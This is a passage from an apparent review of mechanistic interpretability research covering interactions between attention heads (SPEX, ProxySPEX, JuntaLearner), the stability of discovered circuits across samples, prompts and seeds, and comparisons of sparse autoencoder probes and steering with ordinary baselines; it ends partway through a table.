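In GPT-2 Small, the effect of removing head 10.2 depends on whether the Name Movers are present. Removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.05 when they are present and by 0.31 when they are gone, so its interaction with them is 0.26. Head 11.2 itself lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 when the Name Movers are missing.

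Wang and colleagues found such heads by removing all three Name Movers at once, which they could do because they had already traced that part of the circuit. The approach takes little computation, but it works only if the researcher has found the primary heads and grouped them correctly, and self-repair makes primary heads hard to find because it makes them look unimportant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* adds that such searches, guided by hypotheses about what the heads do, do not scale and are no longer standard practice.

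The hypothesis also affected the labels. Wang and colleagues called eight heads backups, but only four of them behave like Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present, so these three seem to always work alongside the Name Movers. The two studies used different ablations, which may explain part of the disagreement.

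### Recovering interactions from many ablations

A researcher can look for interactions without guessing which components interact, by removing many different subsets of components and inferring the interactions from how the output changes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed *SPEX* (Spectral Explainer) to do this efficiently. They designed it to find which words in a prompt jointly drive an answer, but the same mathematics applies to attention heads.

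The method treats the model's output as a function of the subset S that the researcher removes, and rewrites it as a sum with one term for every possible set T:

*f*(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

This is a Fourier transform for on-off variables. F(T) is the size of the term for set T. The term is added if S contains an even number of T's members and subtracted if it contains an odd number.

In the earlier example of two redundant heads, A and B, the output is 1 unless both are removed. The terms are 0.75 for the empty set, 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.25 for the pair. With A removed, the sum is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. With both removed, it is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For two components, the interaction defined earlier is −4 times the pair term, which again gives 1.

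The single terms are no longer 0, because they average over subsets. Removing A doesn't change the output when B is present but lowers it by 1 when B is absent, an average drop of 0.5. With random subsets, even a method that fits only single scores therefore detects both heads, but it still predicts the wrong outputs. Without the pair term, the sum gives 1.25 for the intact model and 0.25 with both heads removed. It explains two-thirds of the variation in the output across the four subsets (R² = 0.67).

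The SPEX papers call this R² "faithfulness". It measures how well the terms predict the output on random subsets, which is different from how much of a behaviour a circuit retains.

With 100 components there are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so nobody can calculate them all. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves only a few components. It then finds them as follows:

1. **Sort the terms into bins.** SPEX chooses the subsets so that a transform of the results adds the terms together in 256 bins. If few terms are large, many of them will be the only large term in their bin.
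2. **Flip some components.** It repeats the runs with certain components switched from removed to kept, or the reverse. A term changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its members.
3. **Read off the members.** Suppose a bin contains 0.3. Flipping head 1 leaves it at 0.3, but flipping head 2 or head 3 alone turns it into −0.3. The term belongs to heads 2 and 3.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** Removing each identified term from the other bins can expose more terms.

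Flipping each component separately would take one repetition per component. SPEX instead flips combinations taken from an error-correcting code, a tool that engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. The total number of ablations is roughly:

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n*

Here 3 is the number of independent ways of sorting the terms, 5 is about the largest number of members a term can have, and *n* is the number of components. That makes about 25,000 runs for 100 components and 38,000 for 1,000. For comparison, 100 components form about 79 million sets of up to five members.

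Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about texts. For long inputs, it predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than scores for individual parts of the input did. Those scores also came from ablating many subsets of the input, so this figure does not measure how much better SPEX is than removing one word at a time.

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini tested an interaction more directly. In an altered trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, yet the model chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. Scoring words individually attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction between those occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing only "trolley" with synonyms made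 little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero, which is good evidence for that one interaction.

On one question dataset, SPEX also picked out the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are a flat list, so matching them doesn't show that SPEX combined the sentences correctly. It also notes that SPEX's developers tested the method on only a handful of datasets.

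### Using trees to save runs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number to about a tenth by using another regularity, which the paper calls hierarchical structure. In SPEX's results, a large term for several words usually came with large terms for smaller sets of the same words. Removing one word from the set for a large term left a set whose own term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

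ProxySPEX uses it in three steps:

1. Remove random subsets and record the model's output for each.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the output. A tree asks a series of questions, such as "Is head 3 present?" and then "Is head 7 present?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of Fourier terms, which an exact formula makes possible, and keep the largest. On two tasks, about 200 terms were enough.

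Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one component at a time. A tree will usually split on head 3 first only if head 3 makes some difference by itself, and a later split on head 7 can then capture how that difference depends on head 7. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than the best individual scores fitted to the same runs.

Butler and colleagues then applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they removed 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions for each subset. Testing one subset took about 1.7 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, so a group took about two and a half hours.

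Because the terms predict the accuracy for any subset of heads, the researchers could calculate which heads to keep for a given number. They tested the choices on the dataset's other 111 questions. In all three groups, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX kept than with those chosen by single scores or with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. According to the 2026 summary by Butler and colleagues, removing heads this way could improve the model's performance on the task. But with so few test questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

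The terms also suggest that heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, and most of them were between heads in the same layer. The experimental design may have contributed to these same-layer interactions. After removing heads, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so if half the heads were removed, the output of the rest was doubled. The effect of one head therefore depended on how many others in its layer remained, which is itself an interaction. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it does not obviously explain why interactions mattered more in later layers.

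### Holding the backups still

SPEX and ProxySPEX detect a backup when some of the random subsets remove both it and the primary head. Another approach is to stop the backup from reacting. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues borrow this idea from philosophical work on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Removing her throw would not save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then break it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw does save it.

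In a network, the researcher holds certain later components, called witnesses, at the values they had on the clean prompt. With M for the components under test and W for the witnesses, and the notation used earlier for patching, the effect is:

Y(*a*, M(*a*), W(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*), W(*a*))

Suppose a Name Mover adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 0.2 while the Name Mover is working but 1.0 when it is removed. Removing only the Name Mover lowers the logit difference by 0.2, because the backup makes up 0.8 of the loss, so the Name Mover's score is 0.2. If the researcher holds the backup's contribution at 0.2 during the removal, the score is 1.0.

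Usually nobody knows in advance which components are the backups. The team therefore draws many random sets of components to patch, draws random witnesses from the components downstream of each set, and averages the effects. They call the result the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE.

In GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification circuit, the backup heads scored higher than the Name Movers when scored alone (0.74 to 0.14). With witnesses, the Name Movers scored higher (1.16 to 0.60). The correction restored the order that Wang and colleagues had described, but we can call that order correct only because people had already worked out the heads' roles by hand.

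### Learning which sets to test

Averaging over random sets takes too many runs in a large model, since most heads do nothing for a given task. JuntaLearner, the team's search algorithm, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head a starting score of 0.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the *k* heads with the highest totals. Draw several sets this way.
3. Patch each set with values from the altered prompt, pin some witnesses or none, and measure how much the logit difference falls.
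4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the fall larger.
5. Repeat, then reduce *k* and continue.

The set size *k* falls from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 Small, and from 142 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. A large set can contain both a primary head and its backup, so it shows an effect that neither would show alone. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were merely in the same large set.

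Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured the removal effect, which is how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch the circuit itself. They also measured task specificity, which is the removal effect minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Each score gives extra weight to small circuits and cannot exceed 1.

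| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, helpful heads first | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of single heads, largest effects first | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, helpful heads first | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
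| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, helpful heads first | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does barely better than exact patching of single heads. Ranking heads by how much they help, instead of by the size of their effect in either direction, improves exact patching far more than switching to JuntaLearner does. The top row looks better partly because it shows the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each combination, chosen by the same score the table reports.

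The advantage over the approximate methods is clearer, especially in the largest model. In Llama, JuntaLearner with one setting beat EAP, EAP-IG and Matryoshka attribution on all three measures when averaged over the tasks. In Qwen3, removing EAP-IG's circuits had as much effect as removing the best methods' circuits on four of the five tasks. But on three tasks, removing them did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the intended one, evidently because EAP-IG had found heads that the model uses for many things.

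The choice of method also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Matryoshka attribution learns by keeping a circuit and patching everything else, while JuntaLearner learns by patching the circuit itself. Accordingly, Matryoshka attribution had the higher faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, and JuntaLearner had the larger removal effect in 12 of them.

These results provide little evidence about witnesses, since the standard settings for all three models pin none. The team estimates that, across all the training runs, pinning every eligible witness lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved task specificity but lowered the other two. So pinning witnesses, the correction that put the Name Movers first in GPT-2, did not generally produce better circuits.

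The evidence for testing components in sets is also modest. The team estimates that starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them works better than training on single heads, for every model and measure. They consider this the clearest sign that sets matter. But each estimated difference is smaller than its standard deviation, so the claim rests on the consistent direction of the differences rather than on any single comparison.

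### Assumptions that remain

SPEX and ProxySPEX depend on there being few large interactions, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail otherwise. In GPT-2 Small, all 36 measured pairs of an S-Inhibition head and an earlier head interact, but the weakest interactions are less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest, so a short list of interactions might still capture most of the effect. ProxySPEX also needs the interactions to be hierarchical, and in simulations its trees did poorly when a few large terms had no smaller terms beneath them. The evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches, not from attention heads.

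Heavily redundant components are especially hard to detect by removing random subsets. Suppose eight heads can each do the same job, and each run removes each head with a probability of one half. All eight are removed together in only one run out of 256, or about 20 of 5,000. In the other roughly 4,980 runs, at least one of the eight remains to do the job, so the results don't show that any of them matters.

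Another assumption is that the tested components include all the important ones. The ProxySPEX experiment tested 96 heads at a time, so it could not detect an interaction between a head in layer 2 and one in layer 31. Its three groups contain less than 3% of the model's pairs of heads. JuntaLearner's main experiments cover all the heads but no MLP blocks. Its faithfulness measurements on the MIB benchmark did include MLP blocks, but its other two measures left them out because patching just the first MLP block in GPT-2 was enough to stop the model from performing any of the tasks. All circuits containing that block would therefore have looked equally good. A head may have a backup in an MLP block that neither experiment could find.

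Removal may also be an unfair test. A random subset in the ProxySPEX experiment removes about half of the heads in three layers, leaving a model that is never used in practice. Interactions averaged over these models may not be the ones that matter in the intact model. Pinning witnesses has a similar problem because it combines altered early activations with later ones that the model would not normally produce from them.

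Interactions between components also depend on the replacement values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component's interaction with the rest of the network depends on how much the patch changes the component, how much changing the prompt alters the activations around it, and how nonlinear the later layers are. If any of these is zero, so is the interaction. When the two prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by removal or by restoration gives nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. When the altered prompt has three new names, the correlation falls to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. A researcher may therefore find no interactions because the two prompts were very similar.

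### The cost compared with testing chosen pairs

A researcher who suspects that two heads back each other up needs only four measurements: the model intact, without the first head, without the second, and without both. They give the interaction directly, without assuming how many other interactions there are. But they don't detect backup heads the researcher didn't think to test, or interactions among three or more heads.

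Each ProxySPEX experiment used 5,000 measurements to study 96 heads. Testing every head and every pair would take 4,657, so ProxySPEX does not save measurements over testing all pairs when the pool is this small. Its advantage is that the same measurements also provide evidence about larger sets, including 142,880 sets of three, and researchers can use them to predict the results of removals that nobody has tried.

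Testing subsets instead of every pair saves more time as the number of heads grows. The 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, which would take about ten days to test at 1.7 seconds each. Butler and colleagues used at most 8 × *n* × log₂ *n* subsets for *n* words. If the same rule works for heads, 1,024 heads would need about 82,000 subsets, which would take 39 hours.

JuntaLearner's running time does not depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of every head, but in the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. It also returns only a ranking, so it can place a primary head and its backup near the top without showing that they are connected.

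Even with a list of interactions, researchers must work out what they mean. Head 10.7, which pushes against the right answer, does only half as much harm once S-Inhibition head 8.6 is removed. The two heads interact positively, as redundant heads do, but they do different jobs. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by studying what each head reads and writes.

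## Whether repeated searches return the same map

EAP-IG contains no random step, so running it twice on the same model and prompts with the same settings gives the same circuit. A more useful check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the particular sample of prompts. If the search finds what is in the network, the circuit should stay much the same.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the Jaccard index, the share of the edges in either circuit that appear in both.

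### New samples, new wordings and single prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample and should come with a measure of its variability. They ran EAP-IG repeatedly on the Mary-and-John, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and changed the prompts in three ways:

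| Change | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the original prompts (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 44 |
| Generate a new dataset | 0.790 | 30 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15 |

A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original dataset with repeats, so it leaves out about 37% of them. This loss of variety may be one reason bootstrapping gave less stable circuits than new data did. The paraphrasing row is not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task.

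The method's settings also affected which circuit it returned. On the Mary-and-John task in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven variants of the method returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. However, these circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The procedure stopped adding edges once a path connected the input to the output, which can happen long before a circuit is faithful. A single edge also has a large effect on the overlap between such small circuits. For example, two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 6 / 8 = 0.75. The result therefore suggests that tiny circuits can depend heavily on the settings, but it is weaker evidence about larger, more faithful ones.

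Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average overlap across bootstrap samples, justify their settings, and add noise to the interventions as a stress test.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the disagreement between samples to the EAP-IG formula. The average gradient in that formula gives every step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one the same weight, even if the edge's value changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step:

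EAP-IG score = (total change in *e*) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step *k*) × (change in *e* during step *k*)

Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 4 in four steps. It rises from 0 to 2 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 2 to 4 over the other three, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 2. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, while CEAP gives 1 × 2 + 0 = 2.

Wu and colleagues proved that when several branches of a network add up, CEAP always ranks them by the effect of patching them, while EAP-IG does not always do so. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about equally faithful.

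Differences caused by rewording the prompts were harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse models, which OpenAI researchers had trained to use few weights, to see whether sparsity would make different templates share one circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the rise was not clear evidence that the templates' circuits had merged.

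This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* goes further in its ICML 2026 abstract and calls a complete circuit impossible. The experiments support the more cautious claim, because they cover a few simple tasks and a limited set of templates.

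A circuit that does well on average can score very poorly on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness score and 1. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme unfaithfulness scores to division by a small number. Suppose that going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the full model's preference for the right verb by 0.01, and the circuit's by 0.21. The gap is 0.20, and dividing it by the full model's change gives an unfaithfulness of 20. On another prompt, the changes are 0.90 and 0.60. The gap is larger, at 0.30, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.33. In the experiments, extreme scores came mainly from prompts where the full model's preference barely changed. They persisted when every prompt had its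 own circuit, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause. Wu and colleagues therefore consider this variation largely harmless and advise against comparing the scores of different prompts.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should then output the target word.

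The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The rule to follow was the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

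| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions (%) | Transfer efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71 | 81 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67 | 93 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53 | 96 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45 | 94 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14 | 97 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. But two runs on the same band differed almost as much as two runs on different bands, so a researcher who ran the search only once per band could easily mistake variation between runs for special machinery for rare words.

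Makou and colleagues then checked what the differing edges do. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.01. Edges that looked specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

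The edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Requiring an edge to appear in only three of the five closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million weights. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several edges can do the same job, ACDC keeps one and drops the others. Small differences between samples determine which one, so keeping only the edges common to all five conditions excludes all of them.

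In a further test that did not depend on the circuits, the researchers inserted the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the run on a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges. In models with more than 70 million weights, any two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right only 78% to 93% of the time. Circuits from the same band, however, agreed no more often than circuits from different bands.

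Circuits also did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Replacing activations with zeros eliminated this advantage, but it also eliminated most of the accuracy in the larger models, so the loss of the advantage is weak evidence.

A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands with matched word lengths, and circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one model. The rarer bands did not consistently have larger circuits this time.

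Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five times for models with a billion weights or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Repeating a search with ACDC takes a lot of computation. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of processor time, nearly ten hours each.

### Edges that the search did not select

The usual test of a circuit can hide how incomplete the circuit is. Suppose a search selects three of the 200 edges leaving an attention head. An edge-level test keeps those three and corrupts the other 197, while a source-level test keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit. Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use the source-level test.

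They applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level testing raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where a set of edges that could barely do the task by itself looked nearly perfect. The 85-point increase applies to these shared edges, not to complete circuits, which start from a much higher accuracy.

Keeping more edges does not always improve a score. When other researchers retested the hand-found Mary-and-John circuit in 2024, ablating edges gave a much higher score than ablating whole heads. The direction and size of the effect depend on the circuit and the metric, so comparing circuits requires testing them all at the same level, whether edges or whole heads.

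Broad transfer means little unless the tests can detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. These removals showed that the two rules used different parts before any circuit search was run.

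| Comparison | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different runs | 0.789 | Circuits keep 99.9% of their accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Added edges give no benefit (efficiency −6%) |

Circuit size alone would produce an expected overlap of about 0.14. The procedure met the researchers' preset criteria for detecting a difference in all six models, so it can distinguish mechanisms as different as copying and table lookup. This control does not show that the procedure would distinguish mechanisms that share many more parts, which a large pretrained model may contain.

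### Why circuits for some variants do not transfer

Rai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since fewer than a third of their 136 pairs of task variants transferred in both directions. The main difference is that they changed the pattern, for example by adding a third name or asking about the eighth box instead of the first, while Makou and colleagues changed only the words. A model can use the same mechanism to copy rare and common words but different mechanisms to find the first and eighth boxes.

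Their standards for a successful transfer also differ. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the noise from the test prompts. By that standard, a drop like the one from common to rare words in the largest Pythia model might well have counted as a failure too.

The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model transferred well, although their overlap was only 0.37. The variants that failed to transfer in either direction had a higher median overlap of 0.45. The numbers are not directly comparable because the models and search methods differ, but they show why researchers need to test circuits on one another's prompts.

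The same caution applies to the template groups that Wu and colleagues found. Overlap is high within groups and near zero between them, a difference far larger than ordinary noise between samples. This suggests separate mechanisms, but their main evidence is still structural. They do describe one case in which they tried to encourage plural verbs by patching a circuit found on another prompt, and this encouraged singular verbs instead.

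### Why a task can have many circuits

There may be no single correct circuit for even a perfect search to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument is based on the number of possible circuits. Suppose four edges add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer. The first and last edges together add 5, and so do the middle two, yet the pairs share no edge.

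Such coincidences become unavoidable in larger networks. Forty edges have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If the output could take only a million distinguishable values, an average of 1.1 million subsets would share each one. Subsets can also give the same answer without producing identical outputs, as long as the right token still scores highest.

The theorem shows that alternative circuits exist. It does not show that a search will return them or that they are equally good explanations. Two sets of edges can add up to the same output on the tested prompts by coincidence but differ on new ones. Testing on more varied prompts can rule out some alternatives, though not necessarily all.

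In toy models, the ambiguity can extend beyond which edges belong to a circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

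### Learned components across random seeds

Methods that learn their components start from random numbers set by a seed, so different seeds can give different results even on identical data. To measure this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers train two dictionaries that differ only in their seed and count how many features in one have a close match in the other.

Repeated searches agree much more when the dictionary is small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096, and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features at a time, so size was not the only difference. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of 15 features five times and matched 93.3% on average. Paulo and Belrose had reported about 30% for large SAEs.

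*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur across seeds, while rare ones vary. This is a difficulty for systematic discovery, because large dictionaries are useful partly for finding rare features that nobody would have thought to look for. The survey recommends reporting this stability along with reconstruction error.

Features that don't match between runs may still describe the same thing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that unstable features lie in regions of activation space that do recur. For example, one run might find four directions at right angles, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and another might find a set starting with (½, ½, ½, ½). The two sets can cover the same four-dimensional space even though every direction in the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its best match in the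 first. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In the same study, pooling recurring features from several runs and training briefly on the result gave more stable dictionaries without worse reconstruction.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar comparison for parameter decomposition. They matched each piece with its most similar counterpart from another seed and averaged the cosine similarities:

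| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that VPD's pieces write | 0.48 |
| Directions that VPD's pieces read | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

Whole pieces score lower because both directions have to match. Training clearly moves different seeds towards similar pieces, but not towards the same set.

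Transcoders trained on each layer's output were the most consistent method in the table across seeds, but they were not the most faithful, and they failed badly when they received one another's errors as inputs. A method can make the same mistake on every run, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat consistency as desirable but less important than mechanistic faithfulness. They also doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

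### No single map, or a more abstract one

One reading of these results is that researchers are mistaken to search for a unique circuit and should instead describe a range of possible circuits, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, treating any single circuit as a sample from that range. The toy models and the theorem directly support this reading.

The other reading is that edges are the wrong level of description. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same when the conditions change, and revising the unit of study accordingly. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change.

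The copying experiments fit this second reading well. The edges varied from run to run, but heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue a repeated sequence were concentrated in the part that all conditions shared. The description "one set of heads marks what came before, and another uses it to copy the next word" would stay accurate even as the list of edges changed.

But a more abstract description is not necessarily unique. Several algorithms fitted the same toy network, and rewording a prompt can change which mechanism a large model uses. The case for a stable abstract description is therefore strong for one simple pattern, such as repeated words, but much weaker for everything people call a single task. Makou and colleagues also leave open whether a model contains several independent routes or one mechanism whose boundary the search draws differently each time. To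 find out, researchers would have to ablate several of the alternative circuits, separately and together.

These results do not show that hand-found circuits are more reliable. Researchers rarely retrace one from scratch, so there are no comparable figures for how much two teams would agree. Wang and colleagues published one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and later work has mostly retested it or used it as a reference. To measure the stability of hand-tracing, several teams would have to study the same model and task without seeing one another's work or a published answer, then test their circuits on one another's prompts.

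## Which approach finds what nobody suspected

Systematic discovery is meant to find parts and behaviours that no researcher would have thought to look for. Whether it does is hard to test, because nobody can list the right answers in advance. Researchers have therefore mostly compared the two approaches on concepts they already know, where hand-chosen methods usually do better.

### Detecting known concepts

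In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on the texts and stored its activations at the last token. They trained five ordinary methods on these activations, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and a small neural network. They trained the SAE probe on only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

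A few readable features might help when the data are poor, since they give the classifier fewer accidental patterns to pick up. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the five ordinary methods. For each task, this person chooses the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then measures its AUC on separate test data. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

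An extra method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. Choosing by validation score selects the SAE probe, which lowers the final test score from 0.90 to 0.88.

With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They also did not improve results on average when training data were scarce, one class was rare, or the researchers had randomly flipped some labels.

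SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it does not respond to the French phrase.

Some apparent successes shrank when the researchers improved the baselines. The SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets when it used only the last token and on 19.6% when it used every token, but the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. An SAE feature also revealed a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation, so a researcher could have found the flaw without an SAE.

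SAEs had an advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 25% of the dataset's labels differed from the vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote much better than logistic regression did, probably because the SAE had learned the feature without labels, so wrong labels could not distort it.

### Steering with known concepts

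Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE features. A language model helped produce 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

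To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

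| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
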